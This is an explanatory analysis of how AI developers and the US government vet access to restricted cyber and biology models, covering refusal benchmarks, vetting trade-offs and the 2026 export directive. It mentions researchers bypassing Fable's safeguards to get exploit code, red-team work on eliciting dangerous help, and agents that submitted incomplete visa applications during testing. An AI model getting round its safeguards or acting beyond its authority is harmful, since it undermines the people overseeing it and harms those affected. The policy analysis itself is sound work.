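OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) reported an internal test of how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login, gaining administrator privileges and combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it.

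Blue made almost no difference here because it removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. In one example, a user asked for a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method.

OpenAI calls its measure a completion rate, but the test measures willingness to answer. An answer containing an exploit that failed to run would still show that the model was willing. In OpenAI's tests of success, the gap between the models was far smaller, and the specialised model did not always win:

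- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on a test named ExploitGym.
- It did worse at finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports.
- On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600.

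GPT-5.6 Sol led ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, so Infosecurity Magazine was wrong to report that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at all tasks. The result also shows that the refusal figures depend heavily on the choice of requests, since Sol is unlikely to have led the test if it had refused 98% of the work.

OpenAI built the test from advanced requests of the kind Red is meant to allow, so the 2.0% does not measure how often Blue interrupts malware analysis or a code review. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described the requests as ones that defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. If that were true, Blue would be nearly useless. The article also noted that TechRadar could not verify the figures independently.

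A later test, RemoteExploitBench, did require success. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies a set of about twenty. Astra's refusals are unsurprising because Blue access alone leaves its standard safeguards in place.

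Passing only the basic check mainly helps with work that stops short of building an attack. That is enough for many security teams, but it hinders researchers who need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so it is better evidence of what the model can do at its best than of how it usually performs.

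### What vetting errors cost

Any vetting process will wrongly admit some applicants and wrongly refuse others. In a hypothetical programme, 10 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, and vetting rejects 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The programme would then admit one malicious applicant and refuse about 500 legitimate ones.

| Applicants | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious | 9 | 1 |
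| 9,990 legitimate | About 500 | About 9,490 |

Vetting reduces the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those approved. But roughly 98% of the people it refuses are not malicious. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against an applicant, and a developer that shared its refusals with other companies would mostly be spreading false accusations.

Stricter vetting soon refuses many more legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. Suppose the programme requires more documents and now rejects 99% of malicious applicants, but also refuses 20% of legitimate ones. On average, it admits 0.1 malicious users instead of one, but turns away about 2,000 legitimate applicants instead of 500. The additional checks therefore refuse almost 1,700 legitimate applicants for each additional malicious one they stop, compared with about 55 for the original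 checks.

Whether opening access to anyone who passes verification is worthwhile depends on what a malicious user could do after getting in. Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 suggests that an impostor with Defense Access gains relatively little, so quick checks and a two-day review are reasonable. An impostor with Red Team Access gets a model that will carry out most of the multi-stage attacks in that test, which justifies asking for more proof even if some honest firms cannot supply it. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

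The number of malicious users admitted also depends on the programme's size. With the same proportion of malicious applicants and the same checks, a programme with 200 applicants would admit 0.02 malicious users on average, or one in every fifty such programmes. Much of the safety of a short list comes from its being short. Advocates of verification have to accept that more malicious users will be admitted and argue that the thousands of additional defenders are worth it.

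Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If every refused applicant in the example did so, and the second review were independent of the first, the number of legitimate applicants wrongly refused would fall from about 500 to 25, while the number of malicious users admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. A developer can limit that rise by keeping the first application and checking the second for changes in the applicant's story. Anthropic also gives applicants for its higher tiers access to a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it, so those refused a higher tier may still have some access.

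The rates in the example are invented because neither company's rules include the number of applicants it refuses or the number of approved users it later removes. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether either programme is too strict or too lax.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

In the example, most of the legitimate applicants who are refused get access on a second application because they were refused by chance. Real refusals will often have a cause, such as a missing document, and the applicant will still lack it a week later. Developers therefore need evidence that most honest applicants have and most impostors would struggle to get, but few documents meet both conditions.

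Written statements are the easiest evidence to fake. A criminal can describe a plausible security job, and a redacted test report hides the details a reviewer would check. Language models have made both easy to produce. However, requiring written statements shuts out almost nobody, and the developer can later compare them with the user's actual requests. A false statement is also a clear reason to end access.

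Identity documents are harder to fake, especially when checked against a live selfie. They establish that a person exists and can be traced, which should deter people who fear prosecution. But they don't show what an applicant intends, and a criminal group can pay somebody with a clean record to apply. Requiring them also excludes people without a suitable document and makes access harder for security researchers who work under a pseudonym. Business registration is weaker proof, since in many countries a company is cheap to set up. The requirement that small testing firms have existed for a year would inconvenience most criminals, but it also delays every honest new firm.

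The strongest documents come from outside bodies that a reviewer can contact directly, because an impostor would have to deceive those bodies as well as Anthropic. Anthropic prefers links to public registries, certification directories and the pages of organisations that issued a certificate, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. This disadvantages organisations that never needed accreditation. A private manufacturer may have three excellent testers but no published annual report, outside security audit or bug bounty programme. Its team could fail the requirements for Red Team Access while a less skilled team at a listed company passed.

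A user's history with the developer is also hard to fake, because an impostor would need patience to imitate months of ordinary security work. But new customers have no such history, and neither do customers whose prompts the developer never stored. Relying on history would favour existing customers over equally trustworthy new ones.

Providers can check some security conditions themselves, so applicants cannot pass by making false statements. Anthropic's console keeps a group of users inactive until their settings meet the tier's requirements, and OpenAI verifies the setup of organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber. A well-organised criminal could still meet these conditions, so they mainly stop outsiders from stealing an approved account. They are hardest on small organisations with no specialist to configure the settings, including some of the defenders that open verification was meant to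 reach.

Most of the evidence used to qualify for Red Team Access shows skill and professional standing, neither of which guarantees good intentions. It helps only because people who have spent years building a professional reputation usually have more to lose. The weakest evidence is probably a recent CVE credit, which can be enough to qualify a testing firm, with no minimum age or number of certified staff. With today's public models, earning a credit takes less expertise than it did a few years ago. This makes it easier for a talented two-person firm that opened last month to qualify, but also for a criminal willing to report one bug honestly.

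## Relying on institutional oversight in biology

Biology programmes focus less on the applicant's own record and more on the applicant's employer. OpenAI asks whether the research fits the organisation's mission, how staff report misconduct, what would stop an insider from abusing the model, and who is in charge of access. Individuals can apply for the lower tier of Daybreak, but OpenAI's main biology programmes take applications from organisations and university laboratories.

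Biology relies on institutional oversight partly because making a dangerous virus takes genetic material, equipment and bench skills, which are easiest to find at an institution. The institution orders the materials, controls the rooms and employs the colleagues who might notice something odd.

A penetration tester can produce a contract in which the owner of a system agrees to the attack. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. The nearest substitute is a committee that weighs the risk to people outside the laboratory before the work begins.

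### The programmes and their terms

The table draws on OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2.

| Programme | Who may apply | Models | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission fits the proposed research | OpenAI's general models | Undated |
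| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards | 28 November 2026 |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | As for Discovery, with a separate review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations | 28 November 2026 |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, without API access | 28 November 2026 |
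| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Mythos 5.2 | 25 November 2026 |

#### Trusted Access for Biology Research

An applicant to this programme has to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. Acceptable purposes include biomedical and public health research, drug, vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, biosafety work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. But a customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. If a group approved for vaccine development moves into another field, it has to tell OpenAI that its application is out of date. Failing to do so is a material breach of contract.

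The customer also makes warranties, or contractual promises, about how it is run. They include:

- **Misconduct reporting:** policies and channels through which staff can raise concerns, such as anonymous reporting.
- **Controls on insiders:** measures such as periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate.
- **A named lead:** someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the programme.

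The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise or violation of the terms. Because suspicion alone triggers this requirement, an institution that waits for its internal investigation to finish will probably miss the deadline.

OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from use of the customer's credentials in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. These penalties give customers some reason to honour their warranties, at least when the customer is a university with assets and a reputation to lose.

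#### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has a separate access route for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised for life sciences research. It launched the first model for American enterprise customers on 16 April 2026 and opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

The launch post gave three criteria: beneficial use, strong governance and controlled access. OpenAI's application form, *Request access* (as it stood in July), gave more detail. The research needed a clear public benefit. The organisation needed much the same governance as for Trusted Access, including a designated person accountable for safety. It also had to restrict the model to people with a defined, approved need and withdraw access promptly when that need ended. The person submitting the form then went through a government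 ID check, so institutional review adds to identity verification without replacing it.

OpenAI's Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, while its Research tier is for work at the frontier. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though it offers less, probably because OpenAI has vetted the organisations in Research more closely and so trusts them with less supervision.

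Approval may cover only part of an institution, so a university email address does not bring every department or laboratory under an existing approval. In an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement, any verified employee with authority to represent it can apply, but an owner or administrator of its account must accept the terms before anyone can use the model. Both tiers are for internal work only. For example, a software company could use GPT-Rosalind in its own research but could not build it into a product for other laboratories.

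OpenAI also sponsors access for some defensive projects through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which invites proposals for work on preparedness and medical countermeasures. According to R&D World, a trade publication, one track supports developers of tools for purposes such as early detection, and another supports governments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is combining the model with its own simulations to design countermeasures.

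#### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic set up its access programme because Fable's biology filters obstruct professional research. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change on 7 August that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Later that month, its *Expanding support for scientists* said Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, and that the first participants had entered the new access programme, which was developed with the US government.

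Under that programme, approved scientists use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. When Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it in September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and general enrolment had not begun. By 25 November, life sciences researchers could apply.

Anthropic's announcements do not list admission criteria for biology, although its cybersecurity tiers have detailed lists of evidence. They also leave unclear whether an individual can qualify. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1's looser safeguards were for vetted individuals and organisations, but the November product page mentions only vetted organisations. Applicants would do well to prepare the governance evidence that OpenAI asks for, though Anthropic may weigh it differently.

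Data storage may matter more to a drug company than to most customers, because its prompts can reveal unpatented compounds. Anthropic stores Mythos 5.2 data for 30 days by default. It exempts eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero data retention, but mentions no such exception for biologists. It plans to offer safety monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI does not automatically turn on zero data retention for customers it approves to use GPT-Rosalind.

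A laboratory without access to Mythos may lose little on some tasks. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reported 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is generally available, but its safeguards could widen the gap for ordinary users.

### Borrowing from biosafety review

Laboratories already have committees that review hazardous experiments. *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*, an undated set of proposals from a working group of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out a demanding version of this review. The proposals cover institutions that work with especially dangerous pathogens or conduct any of seven "experiments of concern" listed by the US National Academy of Sciences in 2004. These experiments include making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily and helping it evade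 diagnostic tests.

Under the proposals, a biosafety and biosecurity committee would assess the risks of each experiment and decide whether it should proceed. There would be a second review before publication. Researchers would order synthetic DNA only from companies that screen the sequence and the customer. Every year, staff with access to the most dangerous materials would undergo drug tests, background and psychological checks, and a structured interview about changes in their lives. Colleagues would be expected to report worrying behaviour.

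NTI therefore wants the person vetted thoroughly, but leaves the vetting to the institution. This makes sense because a supervisor who sees an employee every day can judge them better than an AI developer who sees only an application form and prompts. OpenAI uses a much weaker version of the same idea in its warranties.

A biosafety committee approves an experiment with named organisms and methods, whereas OpenAI approves a customer and a description of its work, and a scientist may then ask the model thousands of questions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions with service agreements, considers both an applicant's biosafety controls and its intended use. The program still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

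Committees that concentrate on physical experiments may also review dangerous work too late, or never see it if it exists only on a computer. A researcher could use a model to design a more transmissible virus, and so create dangerous information, months before anyone files a protocol to build it. If an institution wants its committee's approval to be a useful basis for granting AI access, it needs to send the committee any computational project that falls under the seven categories.

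Extending managed access to specialised biological AI tools is even harder. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that only about 13% of the models in its database were general-purpose, a category that included chatbots and biological models such as Evo 2. Models that predict a pathogen's properties, such as how easily it spreads, were a smaller group but especially relevant to biosecurity. The 2025 differential access framework would support controlling that group more tightly while leaving lower-risk tools open.

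However, many of these tools are already open-source. In Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.1 worked with open-source design and folding tools. A review of Mythos alone would therefore miss some of the tools the scientist is using.

### What an identity check would miss

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them, but he died before any trial and some scientists have disputed the conclusion. An identity check would have confirmed that Ivins was an anthrax expert with a professional reason to ask about anthrax.

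Reviewers assessing an institution can check whether a researcher's colleagues would know where to report a concern about the researcher and whether someone else can cut off their access. They can also compare the request with the institution's work. A question about making a virus more transmissible is easier to explain at an influenza laboratory than at a company that makes cholesterol drugs, even if both employ equally qualified virologists.

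If the Justice Department was right, though, the Army laboratory failed to stop its own employee. An institution can have a whistleblower policy that nobody uses and a biosafety committee that approves whatever its most famous professor proposes. Applicants vouch for their own controls on OpenAI's form, and the person filling it in may have an incentive to describe them optimistically. Inspecting the controls would be far more informative, but it would take longer and cost more, especially for institutions abroad. The developer therefore still has to watch for misuse by approved scientists.

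### Who gets left out

OpenAI's warranties assume an organisation with several layers of staff. In a start-up with two scientists, the person monitoring insider threats would probably be one of the two people who could pose them. Separation of duties is barely possible, and anyone who complained anonymously would soon be identified. A small university laboratory can rely on the university's biosafety committee, complaints procedure and personnel department, while an equally careful community laboratory has to set up its own.

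Independent researchers fare worse because they have no institution to vouch for them. Some could collaborate with an approved university, but the university would have to accept responsibility for someone it does not employ. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to authorised personnel and prohibits sharing credentials, so informally letting an outside researcher use the university's access would break the rules.

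The Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats, is only for American universities. A laboratory in Nairobi would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, which it may not be able to afford even if its biosafety record is excellent.

Researchers without access to the restricted models still have useful tools. OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace with tools for analysing genetic data, does not require access to the restricted model. Anthropic offers free or discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose principal investigator works at an academic or non-profit institution, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. However, Anthropic said in August that it would limit these users to its Opus models for biology and chemistry.

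Excluding people also tends to do less harm in biology than in cybersecurity. A hospital without a strong security model may have flaws that an attacker can exploit tomorrow. A biology laboratory without Mythos mostly works more slowly, which leaves the public more vulnerable to an existing threat only if the laboratory was working on a defence against it. A strict rule is therefore easier to justify in biology, provided that the models really do help people cause serious harm.

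### The evidence from a laboratory trial

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted practical tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

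The percentages correspond to four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have tied the count. A simple 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial could have produced this result even if AI nearly doubled the true success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

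The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they make it harder to conclude that AI was useless. The trial suggests, more narrowly, that models from mid-2025 did not enable many novices to complete the whole process.

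#### Why the result does not clear later models

Models have improved since the trial. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an article by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes scores rising over successive generations of models on tests of skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions, but models continue to improve on the questions they do answer.

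Some newer tests include physical results. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1's protein designs to two outside organisations, which confirmed that nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. However, the model only had to produce the designs and experienced laboratories did the rest, whereas the novices in the trial had to do the bench work themselves.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable randomised trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 by having experts try to elicit dangerous help, running automated tests and pairing PhD-level biologists with AI experts in an exercise. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its safety policy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that this conclusion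 depended largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. It also argued that Anthropic should have given the model more computing power during testing or explained why it had not.

Finding qualified assessors is difficult. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* noted that most expert red teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests. The evidence of misuse is also unsettled. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons development, but Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported that the claim met some scepticism.

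#### Why it does not justify a particular rule

The trial gives little direct support for restricting access, since it found no clear benefit from AI. Anthropic, however, treats biological misuse as a priority because the consequences could be very severe and the risk is becoming more plausible. That is a reasonable argument for caution before anyone has proved harm, but it could support several rules. A developer could admit only large institutions, verify individuals, or open its models to everyone while blocking a short list of the most dangerous requests.

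Results from novices are also weak evidence about the people whom institutional review is meant to control. A trained virologist already knows how to keep cells alive and may need help with only one difficult step. AI could therefore be far more useful to a malicious insider than to a beginner, or the insider might know enough not to need it. A trial that could guide admission rules would include trained biologists and set them harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. Some would use current models with safeguards on, and others would use them with safeguards lifted.

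## Government approval of users

A developer vetting an applicant has the applicant's documents, public registries and perhaps a history of prompts, but it has no intelligence service. During 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the strongest American models, in one case by legal order and in others by asking companies to cooperate.

### Why a government would want a say

Governments have long controlled exports of dual-use goods, and supporters of a government role see restricted AI models as another such good. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares these models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which are already covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. On this view, a model that can break into a power company's network is a national asset that hostile states would want.

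Intelligence agencies also have information that AI companies lack. For example, a foreign intelligence service could set up a penetration testing firm with qualified staff, a genuine CVE credit and a professional website. The firm could satisfy every item on Anthropic's list for Red Team Access, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might know who funds the firm.

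Governments may also be better placed than developers to answer for decisions about who gets access. A developer earns money from each customer it admits, but strangers suffer most of the damage if a customer turns out to be a criminal. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was talking about making developers responsible for harm, but the same reasoning applies to choosing users. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

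Secret intelligence is a better argument for letting the government veto users than for letting it choose them. The NSA may well know that a testing firm is a front, but this does not help it choose between a water company in Ohio and a hospital network in Texas. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows a good deal about weak infrastructure, but it could pass that on to developers as advice rather than choosing users itself.

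### Executive Order 14409

Before June, officials reviewed some models by agreement with the companies but did not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a more formal arrangement. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in three steps:

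1. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of cyber capabilities, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

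The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) instead described the period as a review before public release.

Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But he preserved the powers that other laws gave government departments. Elsewhere in the order, he told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

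The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping America's lead in AI. The order left several agencies to work out the details of the framework by 1 August.

### The June export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, it received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

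American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country much like shipping it abroad, which explains why the rule also covered foreigners in the United States. There is some reason to consider nationality, since American courts would struggle to punish someone who misused the model from overseas, but it is a crude test of trustworthiness. As written, the rule cut off a French engineer defending a bank in New York but not an American criminal. In practice, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

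The Commerce Department gave no specific reason in its letter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write that exploit code. If these results are right, the directive took almost no capability away from attackers.

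Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had outside support. AsiaOne reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration about their concerns, according to Combs in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, so the government may have known something worse and kept it secret.

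Access returned in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Project Glasswing had included about 200 members, some of them foreign.

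Fable remained unavailable for several more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. Officials evidently trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable back the next day.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but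 interrupts harmless coding work more often.

According to the technology site Noqta (2026), Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Noqta is a weak source for this, but the Commerce Department could presumably reimpose them whether or not Lutnick said so.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On the day Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said it had told the government that these customers were taking part. AsiaOne, and Wingrove and Metz, made the stronger claim that the government had approved them. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Axios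 reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026), relaying the report, described a programme named Gold Eagle that would create a central government body to choose the partners. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval.

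The White House replied that participation was voluntary, in effect denying that developers needed its permission. This is compatible with CNBC's report, because a developer could be free to stay out of the arrangement but have to accept the government's choice of users once it joined.

In his June order, Trump asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, choosing who may use a model goes beyond the job he described.

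Officials presented the finished framework to the leading AI companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would cover the top models of US developers and exempt open-weight models. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

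By then, trusted-partner status was possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at about 100 in August. There may be more than one list, since the administration approved partners for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 separately. Either way, the United States has far more than 100 rural hospitals alone, so few of the small operators in Trump's order can have been approved.

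### October to December

On 4 October, Trump created a task force under Clayton named the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. At its first meeting, it commissioned a study of three areas of risk, one of them biosecurity and dual-use applications, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its report is also meant to cover civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has talked mainly about how companies should report incidents, citing one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

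When the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) on 9 October, there were still no public criteria for trusted partners. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA listed concerned the choice of users.

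An organisation that wants to become a trusted partner still has no published rules to follow. The developers' own criteria are only a partial guide, because the government also takes part in reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

### Orders and requests

Only the June directive legally compelled a company to cut off its users, though accounts of these events often treat everything the White House wanted as an order.

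| Government action in 2026 | Legal force | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to withdraw Fable 5, undated | None | Anthropic resisted, according to Politico |
| Export directive, 12 June | Binding | Anthropic complied and objected publicly |
| Permission to restore Mythos 5, 26 June | Partial relief from the directive | Anthropic restored access for approved US organisations |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, announced 26 June | None | OpenAI complied and objected publicly |
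| Framework under Executive Order 14409, August | Voluntary | Leading companies agreed |
| Reported request to delay sharing models with UK testers, September | None | Neither company confirmed it to ITPro |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary; "morally binding", according to Trump | Six companies signed |

The Center for American Progress argues that when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, because a company that refuses a request may then be ordered to comply, and both companies were preparing to go public, when a sudden shutdown would be especially expensive. De Mooy also suspects the companies calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

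Insurance Journal (2026) went further, reporting that the administration had created the licensing regime that Trump had promised to avoid. In practice, a developer that needs official permission to restore a model is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. Legally, though, there is no contradiction, because Trump had said only that his new framework did not authorise licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on export powers that he had left in place.

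A government request can be harder for customers to contest than an order. An order comes with a document, a date and a department to complain to, but a customer denied access after a private conversation between a developer and the White House may never learn that the government was involved.

### Access outside the United States

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the directive barred foreign governments and companies as well as individuals. Older models remained available. But customers abroad had learned that the US government could remove a product within hours, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that they might decide not to rely on American AI in the long term.

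Planning for such a loss is a matter for each organisation's own policy, but governments worried about it too. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports much talk of "tech sovereignty" at the G7 summit that week, although leaders knew they could not rely only on domestic models. The European Union does not appear to have formally responded to the directive. The US State Department told Combs that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance, which is unlikely to reassure an ally that has just lost access.

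The change is clearest in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1 in September, the first time it had done so. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model when it was released. If so, even foreign members of Glasswing, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, lacked access at that point. The Financial Times reported that British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

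Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This is consistent with the official's statement if American testers go first and the British get a model before launch only when the developer leaves enough time.

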